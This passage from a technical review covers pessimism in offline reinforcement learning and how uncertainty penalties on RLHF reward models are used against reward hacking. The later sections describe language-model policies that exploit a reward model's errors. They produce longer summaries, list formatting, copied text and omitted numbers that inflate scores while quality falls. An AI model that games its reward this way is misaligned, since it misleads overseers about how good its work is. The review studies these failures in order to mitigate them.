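A policy that beats the best logged trajectory is not just copying one recorded episode, but it may have combined good parts of different episodes without reaching new states. The best trajectory is also a fairly low standard, since the logged policies were maximising a different reward. MBPO beat it on the jumping task without pessimism, so pessimism is not always necessary. On ant-angle, BRAC-v, which doesn't use a model, averaged 2,333, matching the best trajectory.

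Generalisation had a clear limit when Yu and colleagues changed the angle at which the four-legged robot had to run:

| Required angle | Average logged return | Best logged return | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

At 60 degrees, MOPO did no better than the average logged episode, and its standard deviation of 1,104 was larger than its average return. A penalty can make the policy less likely to rely on bad predictions, but it doesn't add information about movements missing from the data.

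MOPO also fell short of the best logged trajectory in a simulator of HIV treatment, where a policy chooses doses of two drugs. The data came from the first 200,000 steps of SAC's training. MOPO averaged 13,485, compared with 15,986 for the best logged trajectory and 11,709 for BEAR, a model-free offline method. SAC trained online reached 25,716.

### Narrower data, robot hands, mazes and images

Results on other benchmarks are less favourable to model-based methods. The NEUBAY paper gives these averages:

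| Benchmark | MOPO | MOBILE | Best model-based method | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoRL robots | 28.5 | 60.7 | VIPO, 73.3 | CQL, 56.1 |
| Adroit | 13.5 | 20.8 | MoMo, 28.1 | ReBRAC, 35.2 |
| AntMaze | Not included | 0.0 or 28.9 | LEQ, 64.9 | Not included |

NeoRL's data are narrower than D4RL's because they come from more deterministic policies. On NeoRL, MOPO roughly matches CQL on HalfCheetah, averaging 56.1 to CQL's 56.7, but it scores only 6.2 on Hopper and 23.2 on Walker2d, where CQL scores 52.4 and 59.1. MOPO's overall average drops from 70.3 on D4RL to 28.5 on NeoRL. This drop reflects different tuning as well as harder data, because the D4RL scores come from Sun and colleagues' tuned version and the NeoRL scores come from the original NeoRL paper.

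Adroit tasks use a simulated robot hand with up to 28 controls to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The datasets of human demonstrations contain only 5,000 to 10,000 transitions. On the human pen data, the demonstrations average 88.7. ReBRAC, a model-free method, scores 103.2 and behavioural cloning scores 71.0, while the model-based methods MOPO, MOBILE and VIPO score 10.7, 30.1 and 52.6. Most methods score close to zero on the door and hammer tasks.

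The Adroit results also show how a weak baseline can change a ranking. On the human pen data, *VIPO* reports a score of 25.8 for behavioural cloning, so VIPO's 52.6 appears twice as good. The NEUBAY paper reports 71.0 for behavioural cloning from a separate set of experiments, and VIPO is clearly worse than that.

In AntMaze, COMBO reaches the goal in 80.3% of episodes in the smallest maze, but never in the medium or large ones. MOBILE averages 0.0 in Park and Lee's experiments and 28.9 with another group's tuning. A better model helps on some of these tasks. Replacing LEQ's model with VIPO's raised the average from 61.0 to 64.9 on a set of mazes that includes two very large ones, although success on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 26.5%.

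Model-based AntMaze scores are also hard to compare with model-free ones. Some model-based methods, such as NEUBAY, copy the environment's rule for ending episodes. Because an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, this rule reveals where success occurs. The NEUBAY paper therefore leaves out model-free methods on this benchmark.

When observations are camera images, the method must also learn a compact state from pixels. On the image-based V-D4RL benchmark, RAVL averaged only 37.6 even with a dynamics penalty.

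### A real robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) ran their MOPO-style method on a physical ANYmal D robot in *Offline Robotic World Model*. Their dynamics model, RWM-O, takes the last 32 observations (0.64 seconds) as input and learns to predict eight steps ahead, using its own predictions as input for later steps. The penalty comes from disagreement among the model's five output heads. The planner, MOPO-PPO, replaces SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. It trains in 4,096 parallel imagined environments, with 100 steps per iteration.

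The first experiments compared the methods in simulation on a robot arm reaching for targets, a humanoid walking and ANYmal D walking. Each method was trained on random, medium, expert and mixed datasets. On the two walking tasks, MOPO-PPO consistently outperformed MBPO-PPO, the version without an uncertainty penalty. Policies trained without a penalty fell or collided with objects. The advantage was smaller for the arm, where the unpenalised methods did well if the data had good coverage.

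The penalty weight still needed careful tuning. Low weights led to the model exploitation described earlier, while at weights of 2 or more the robot often stood still or made small, ineffective movements.

For the hardware test, Li and colleagues recorded about one hour of walking, or 180,000 transitions. An existing controller followed random velocity commands inside a rectangular safety area. Before each command, the system predicted where the robot would end up and drew another command if that position was outside the area. The researchers then trained a new policy offline and ran it on the robot. They describe it as the first walking policy learned entirely from offline data with a model-based method and deployed on hardware.

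The evidence from the real robot is a video, with no measured score or comparison with an unpenalised policy. All the recorded data came from a competent controller that never fell or collided, so the penalty mainly had to keep the new policy close to that behaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real data and the penalty were not enough for fully stable training. The recordings lacked the contact labels needed to calculate the reward, and they recommend adding simulated data that include them. This recommendation weakens their claim that the method removes the need for a physics simulator.

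## Pessimism about dynamics when the reward is wrong

The guarantees for MOPO (Yu et al.) and MOReL (Kidambi et al.) assume a known reward function that is the same in the learned model and the real environment. If that function differs from what the designer wants, the theorems still hold, but the good performance they guarantee is on the wrong objective.

### A correctly predicted reward can still be wrong

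Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the predicted state, so that the uncertainty penalty also applies when a model predicts a reward of 0.9 where the log would have shown 0.4. This doesn't help when the log records 0.9 for behaviour the designer would rate at 0.4, because all the networks learn from the same labels. With enough data they agree on 0.9, and the penalty shrinks towards zero.

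Suppose the logged and intended rewards differ by at most ε_r at any state-action pair. A policy's two returns then differ by at most ε_r/(1 − γ). Applying this to the learned policy π̂ and to a comparison policy π turns MOPO's theorem into

J_intended(π̂) ≥ J_intended(π) − 2λε_u(π) − 2ε_r/(1 − γ)

With ε_r = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 20, and the highest possible return is 100. An ensemble cannot estimate ε_r because the dataset does not contain the intended reward.

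Yu and colleagues acknowledge reward design as a separate difficulty in their discussion of broader impact. Their jumping task showed that MOPO can optimise a new reward by going beyond the logged behaviour. If the reward is mistaken, optimising it can also lead the policy into unfamiliar states, as far as the penalty allows.

### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

A wrong reward does surprisingly little harm on some benchmarks. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaced the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. It trained five model-free algorithms on the altered data and measured the true return, averaged over ten training runs.

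The table gives normalised scores for one of the five, ATAC, which trains its critic adversarially to be pessimistic. The last row is the average over the 12 datasets used for most comparisons in this literature.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
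| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Average of 12 | 39.7 | 64.4 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 48.2 |

On Hopper's medium data, all three wrong rewards gave better policies than the true reward. But the results depend on the algorithm. CQL scored 81.4 on Walker2d medium with the true reward, but 2.0 with zero rewards and 1.2 with random rewards.

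Two choices in the set-up helped agents trained on the wrong rewards. The researchers removed the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d falls, so falling always took the agent outside the data. They also tuned the degree of pessimism for each dataset and type of reward, using the true return in the simulator. The results therefore show that a suitable degree of pessimism exists, but a user with only the wrong reward could not find it this way.

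### Why staying near the data can be enough

The paper attributes the results to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, maximising the logged reward while staying within the state-action pairs that the data cover. The paper calls this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". If the data are biased so that nearly every policy that stays within them for a long time is also good at the task, the logged reward hardly matters.

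Suppose a negated reward gives Hopper −1 for every step of hopping, for a discounted return of −100 at γ = 0.99. If the critic valued a fall at zero, the best policy would be to fall immediately. But the data contain no falls, and ATAC's value estimates can go as low as −200, twice the worst possible discounted return. If the critic's value for a fall is near −200, hopping becomes the better choice.

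The bias in the Hopper and Walker2d data comes from the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. In Hopper's medium data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that imitates the long episodes also moves forward quickly.

In Hopper, the robot can survive without moving forward. It earns one point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. When trained on the random data with the negated reward, ATAC's policy stayed upright for 959 steps on average, compared with 22 in the data. Its score of 30.5 corresponds to a true return of about 970, or roughly one point per step, so the robot must have mostly stood still. This is the expected solution to the constrained problem, because standing still earns the least true reward among the ways of staying upright.

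In a small grid world, the dataset had 100 identical episodes that reached a goal and 400 that touched lava and stopped early. Behavioural cloning imitated the majority and went into the lava. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reached the goal with all four types of reward, because it gave the lowest possible value to the point where an episode stopped early.

### Conditions and failures

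The main theorem in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* requires the data to cover an optimal policy and the algorithm to be pessimistic enough. It also requires a positive data bias, which means that any policy that approximately solves the constrained problem with the wrong reward must be close to optimal for the true reward. The paper gives three situations in which this holds:

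- An optimal policy collected all the data, so the only way to stay within the data is to act optimally.
- Longer episodes are closer to optimal, as in most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets.
- The wrong reward ranks the policies within the data in the same order as the true reward.

Robustness to wrong rewards weakens when the data allow many ways to survive. Every wrong reward lowered ATAC's score on the varied medium-replay datasets. More varied data can therefore make a policy more sensitive to a wrong reward, although they also raise the best performance that the true reward can produce. In HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. On its medium-expert data, the wrong rewards roughly halved ATAC's score and left it well below behavioural cloning.

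### The analysis of MOReL and MOPO

The paper analyses versions of MOReL and MOPO that learn the reward, but it does not test any model-based algorithm. The analysis centres on the set of all reward functions that match the logged labels on the data and take any values between −R and 1 elsewhere. An algorithm is R-admissible if, under every function in this set, its policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. The set includes the logged reward minus a large penalty for leaving the data, and a policy that does well under this function must rarely leave the data.

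The theorem requires R to be at least K/δ + 2, where δ is a small tolerance for leaving the data and K bounds how much logged reward a policy could gain by leaving it slightly. With K = 10 and δ = 0.1, R must be at least 102, although the logged rewards lie between −1 and 1. In the MOReL variant, reaching an unknown state-action pair must then incur a penalty of at least 102 at every later step, for a discounted total of at least 10,200 at γ = 0.99. MOReL's original analysis uses a penalty equal to the largest reward, which is 1 on this scale.

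The variant also changes when a state-action pair counts as known: all models that fit the data must nearly agree on its reward and next state. In the finite problems that the proof covers, nothing constrains the reward of a pair missing from the data, so one model can set it to 1 and another to −1. The variant therefore treats every such pair as unknown, and the proof that it has a survival instinct relies on this inability to generalise beyond the data.

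Under the paper's conditions, MOPO would also need a penalty of about 10,200 outside the data in this example, far more than Yu and colleagues use, and the paper omits the proof. It is therefore unclear whether MOPO and MOReL, as people run them, resist wrong rewards as well as ATAC does.

### A safety property or a weak test of the reward

Pessimism may provide some protection against mistakes in the reward. If the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm should rarely reach an unsafe state, whatever the reward. To test this on 16 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which robots must avoid hazards, researchers kept the true reward, deleted every unsafe transition and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety method on each task.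 But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its cost was about three to six times the limit.

This protection depends entirely on the data. If the recorded behaviour is harmful or prejudiced, the same tendency preserves it, and the paper warns that relabelling the data with a better reward may not easily correct it. If a designer fixes a mistake in the reward, the policy could hardly change.

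The results can also be read as evidence about the benchmark. ATAC kept 85% of its average score when every reward was set to zero. Its average fell by 2 points on Hopper, 10 on Walker2d and 17 on HalfCheetah, so a high Hopper score is weak evidence that a method uses the reward well. The paper recommends training with wrong rewards as a control, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of staying near the data.

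Tests with robot arms on the Meta-World benchmark gave similar results. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of episodes with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, while behavioural cloning succeeded in 58%. But the researchers had changed the environment so that successful episodes ended with a terminal signal, which marked them as successes even when the reward was wrong.

Both readings can be true, because pessimism can protect against a wrong reward on the datasets that test the reward least. The HalfCheetah results suggest that this protection is unreliable when the data include both good and bad behavior, since a policy can stay within the data by following either.

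### Learning the reward from comparisons

When nobody can write down a suitable reward, a person can instead compare pairs of trajectories. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine such comparisons with a learned dynamics model. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]))

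where R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Their framework keeps one set of plausible dynamics models, based on the logged transitions, and one set of plausible reward functions, based on the comparisons. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over both sets, which extends Uehara and Sun's max-min approach to the reward. The algorithm as written subtracts two penalties from the predicted reward of a trajectory:

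R̂(τ) − u_R(τ) − u_T(τ)

The reward penalty u_R is the largest disagreement about the trajectory's total reward among the plausible reward functions, and u_T measures disagreement about the dynamics. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 10, a dynamics penalty of 1 and a reward penalty of 1, while another has a predicted return of 14, a dynamics penalty of 1 and a reward penalty of 6. A planner that subtracts only the dynamics penalty would choose the second plan, which scores 13 to the first plan's 9. If it subtracted both penalties, it would choose the first plan, which scores 8 to the second plan's 7.

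When the comparisons use logged trajectories, the bound on the shortfall from the optimal policy has two terms. One shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions and the other with the square root of the number of comparisons, so collecting more transitions does not reduce uncertainty about the reward. The reward term also includes a factor that grows quickly with the range of possible returns. It is about 5 when returns can differ by at most 1, and about 150 when they can differ by 5. The factor grows because a comparison between a very good and a very bad trajectory almost always has the same result, so it provides little information about the size of the difference.

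Pace and colleagues propose Sim-OPRL, an algorithm that collects comparisons between rollouts from the learned model instead of between logged trajectories. It selects these rollouts optimistically, to learn about policies that might be optimal, and then chooses its final policy pessimistically. They report that in several environments this worked better than collecting comparisons between logged trajectories.

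The guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the chosen class of functions and that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The reward penalty therefore covers uncertainty from too few comparisons. If people consistently prefer trajectories that only look successful, more comparisons will make the algorithm more confident in the wrong reward.

### Restricting the actions: PRC

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) guards against errors in the learned reward by limiting the policy's actions. The method, PRC, first learns a reward model from comparisons and a policy that imitates the data. It then trains a new policy whose actions must stay within a fixed distance of the imitating policy's action. If the imitating policy would apply a torque of 0.3 and the limit is 0.1, the new policy can choose any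 torque from 0.2 to 0.4.

A common alternative subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the imitating policy, but a large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh the penalty. PRC's limit holds however large that error is, although many small deviations could still lead to unfamiliar states.

PRC takes the environment's transitions as given instead of learning a model of them, so it has no pessimism about dynamics and is offline only with respect to the preferences. Xu and colleagues tested it on nine D4RL datasets, using a million pairs of 20-step clips for each. They generated the preferences from the true rewards with the Bradley–Terry model.

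| Method | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 48.8 |
| Learned reward, no restriction | 57.9 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 58.9 |
| Learned reward, then the offline algorithm IQL | 65.3 |
| PRC | 74.4 |
| IQL with the true reward | 81.2 |

The KL penalty raised the score of unrestricted training by only one point. In some of those runs, the return under the learned reward rose while the true return fell, or the reverse. In the examples that Xu and colleagues show for PRC, the two returns moved together. The scores are for the best policy found during training.

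ATAC trained with all rewards set to zero averaged 70.0 on the same nine types of data, so much of PRC's score may not depend on the preferences. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different algorithms and tuning. The clearest sign that the learned reward helped PRC is on HalfCheetah, where PRC averaged 56.2 and ATAC with zero rewards averaged 41.1.

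## Uncertainty penalties on reward models for language models

Developers often train language models against a reward model learned from human comparisons. Like a dynamics model, the reward model is fit to a limited dataset, and the policy trained against it tends to exploit its errors. Several research groups have therefore lowered the reward model's scores where its estimates seem uncertain.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

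1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses. The result is the reference policy π_ref.
2. Show people pairs of responses to the same prompt x and record which one they prefer. Train a reward model r(x,y) to predict these choices under the Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is log(1 + exp(−[r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)])).
3. Train the policy π, usually with PPO, to maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

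Best-of-n selection is a simpler alternative to the third step. It samples n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for n = 64.

Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style among the symptoms.

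### How the parts correspond

| Offline model-based learning | RLHF |
|---|---|
| State and action | Prompt and response |
| Recorded transitions | Recorded preferences between responses |
| Dynamics model | Reward model |
| Model exploitation | Overoptimisation |
| Staying near the behaviour policy | KL penalty to the reference policy |

The correspondence is imperfect because in RLHF a whole response usually counts as one action, so there is no state error to compound. If the reward model is wrong by at most 0.01 on every response, its estimate of a policy's average reward is also wrong by at most 0.01. In MOPO's analysis, a dynamics error of 0.01 could reduce return by 99 points at γ = 0.99. Treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an action does not introduce dynamics errors, because the next state is just the text so far plus the new token, though PPO's critic can still make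 bootstrapping errors.

The KL penalty also measures distance from the reference policy, which may not have written the responses that people compared. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference and still produce responses unlike the reward model's training data. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, point out that the penalty can also become a bonus for a bad response, because PPO estimates it for each sampled response as β log(π/π_ref). If the current policy gives a bad response a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.004, the logarithm is −1.39, so subtracting the penalty raises the reward by 1.39β.

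Comparing two responses only determines the difference between their rewards. One reward model might score them 1 and 3, and another might score them 5 and 7. Both predict the same preference, but their scores for each response have a standard deviation of 2, which would look like uncertainty in an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) removes most of this ambiguity by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards towards zero.

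The most important difference is that a preference label is someone's judgement and may be wrong, whereas a recorded transition shows what happened. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats this disagreement as a second source of uncertainty, alongside the reward model's own, and discounts the reward for both. Neither source reveals a mistake that nearly all annotators make, just as uncertainty estimates don't reveal a wrong logged reward.

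### Combining the scores of several reward models

Coste and colleagues train an ensemble of k reward models and compare three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean, which is not pessimistic;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose four reward models score three responses:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
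|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9975 |
| B | 4, 3.5, 0.5, 4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.9375 |
| C | 5.0, 4.9, 5.1, 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9975 |

B has the higher mean score, but A has the higher minimum. A also scores higher under the variance rule, but only narrowly, and B would score higher if λ were below about 0.47. The right choice depends on whether the one model's low score for B reflects a real fault.

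Now suppose C is a bad response, such as a long, confident answer to a different question. All four models give it a score near 5, so it wins under every rule. Even raising λ to 100 would lower its score only to 4.5, because the penalty depends on how much the models' scores differ, and here they barely do.

The variance is in squared units of reward, so the right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead, which avoids this problem.

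### One formula for all three rules

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each model's score equal weight. They then apply the soft worst case from robust planning to this reward, with Q as the adversary's distribution:

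min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)} = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary's best choice is to weight each score in proportion to exp(−r/β). For response B with β = 1, this puts about 90% of the weight on the score of 0.5.

As β grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. In between, its first two terms are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The rule is exact if the rewards are Gaussian and approximate otherwise:

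| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.94 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.99 | 0.85 | −1.25 |

At β = 1, the exact formula ranks A above B by a wider margin than the variance rule does, because B's scores include one very low value. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives B a reward below B's lowest score, the same failure as in robust planning. The exact formula never gives a reward below the lowest score, so it cannot lower C's reward below 4.9.

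Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF, so that λ no longer needs tuning. They acknowledge that β and the KL weight have distinct roles and that equating them is a simplification. The resulting λ can be very large. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, which would imply λ = 50, although they found that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n selection.

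The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 instead of k, which lowers B's score at λ = 0.5 from 1.94 to 1.58. The choice of divisor can therefore matter as much as a sizeable change in λ.

The paper also derives a formula with the opposite sign, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument without an adversary. Under that formula, uncertainty raises the reward. Uncertainty alone therefore does not require pessimism, which follows from wanting protection against a worst case.

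### What the theory guarantees

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that pessimism can be necessary when learning from preferences. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary reward-model training finds the weights θ that make the recorded choices most likely. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

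If a response appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck, maximum likelihood raises its score as far as the limits on θ allow. More comparisons between the other responses do not correct this error.

The pessimistic version applies CPPO's max-min approach to the weights θ. In the four-response problem, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In general, leaving out a small regularisation term, the loss relative to the optimal policy π* is at most

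c · √[(d + log(1/δ))/(g²n)] · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (E[φ(x,π*(x))] − v)‖

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is a constant, and g shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows. The matrix Σ summarises how the features differed between the compared responses, and v is a reference feature vector that the user chooses.

The last factor expresses the coverage condition. Suppose the compared responses typically differ by 1 in accuracy but by only 0.1 in length, and the two differences are uncorrelated. If the optimal policy differs from v by 1 in accuracy, the factor is 1. If it differs by 1 in length instead, the factor is 10, and the same guarantee needs 100 times as many comparisons. The compared responses must therefore differ in the features that make the optimal policy good. As with pessimistic value iteration, the data need not cover every bad policy.

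Subtracting v matters because comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. If every response shares a feature, no comparison can determine its weight, but that weight does not affect which response is best. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss that matches their guarantee, up to constants, for problems with a given degree of coverage. But the guarantee assumes that the features are fixed and that the true reward is in the model class. Like the guarantee of Pace and colleagues, it does not cover systematic mistakes in people's judgements. The algorithm is also difficult to run with a neural network that learns its own features. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical approximation.

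### Tests against a synthetic gold reward model

Human evaluation is expensive, so many experiments use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models and later scores the policy. Researchers treat its score as the true reward, which they can then measure throughout training.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and a policy with 1.4 billion. They trained ensembles of five proxies on 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The proxies in an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

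The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO, where both pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement between the proxy reward models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only about 20% when it used the variance rule with λ = 0.1. The variance penalty thus kept the policy near responses on which the proxies agreed.

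Many values of λ worked well, so the method did not need careful tuning, unlike MOPO. Ensembles of four and five performed similarly, and both did better than ensembles of three. However, the labels were reversed at random rather than in favour of a particular kind of response, so the experiment could not test whether an ensemble resists a bias that all annotators share.

Zhai and colleagues reduced the number of weights they had to train for an ensemble by using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights for each member and leaves the large pretrained network unchanged. Members trained this way tend to be too similar, so the training loss also rewarded differences between their added weights. The researchers then subtracted the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward and kept a separate KL penalty. They tested the method, UP-RLHF, on summarisation and dialogue, with policies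 of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. They report that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimisation. They measured this with gold reward models, even for dialogue, where the data had human labels.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BSPO, which uses next-token prediction instead of disagreement to identify unfamiliar tokens. The reward model learns to predict the next token in its own training responses as well as the reward. If the policy chooses a token that this prediction does not support, the critic assigns it the lowest possible value, r_min/(1 − γ), while supported tokens keep their ordinary value estimates. The penalty resembles MOReL's HALT state, with unfamiliar tokens in place of unknown state-action pairs.

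Dai and colleagues first checked whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable rewards. They paired responses produced during training with responses from the initial policy, and compared the proxy's preferences with the gold model's. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on only 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones (guessing would give 50%).

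They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and reached the highest level of any method. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including ensembles of four proxies combined by the minimum or the variance rule. Ordinary training produced many more unsupported tokens as it overoptimised, whereas BSPO kept their number low. BSPO also moved further from the initial policy than KL-penalised training could without overoptimising, which suggests that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of where the reward model is reliable.

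The proxy was wrong about a quarter of the time even on supported responses, which BSPO does not penalize. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, that unfamiliar prompts may need separate treatment, and that human preferences vary more than a gold model's.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference labels for dialogue and summarisation, and labels for whether one text follows from another for a factuality task. They suspected that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would make similar mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines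 five reward models that started from different pretrained models, while the members of a "finetune ensemble" all started from the same one.

All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary validation data. At the largest size, accuracy on summarisation averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretrained networks were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, their picks differed on more than half of the prompts. Disagreement increased further during PPO training, particularly with a weak KL penalty.

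The pretrain ensembles worked best. On summarisation with the largest reward models, best-of-n selection beat the reference policy's responses this often, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% |

The aggregation rule made little difference. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum generally did worse than the other rules. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining diverse models rather than from an explicit penalty. This differs from Coste and colleagues' result with noisy synthetic labels, where the pessimistic rules avoided the overoptimisation seen with the mean.

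PPO still caused overoptimisation, most often with single reward models and least often with pretrain ensembles. The larger reward model used as a judge was trained on the same preferences as these models, so it could make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared responses using PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences. Its comparisons showed more overoptimisation, which suggests that evaluations by a related reward model can be too favourable.

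They then looked for changes that the whole ensemble rewarded and found five:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries became about twice as long.
- The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source also doubled.
- Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter.
- The same training made them omit numbers.

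The last two changes show how a sensible objective can go wrong, since a summary that says very little is unlikely to contradict its source but is less useful. The human data contained a slight preference for the changes in summary length and copying, and training greatly amplified it. Eisenstein and colleagues found no such preference for lists in the data.

These responses resemble C in the example because every reward model scores them highly. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A dynamics ensemble fails the same way when all its members predict a path through a wall.

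### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid an ensemble by using the last hidden layer of a single reward model. Let e be that layer's representation of a prompt and response, and let M summarise the representations in the preference data. Their uncertainty estimate is

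u = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where b controls the width of the confidence region. The estimate is large if the response differs from the training data in directions that the data rarely cover. The theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network.

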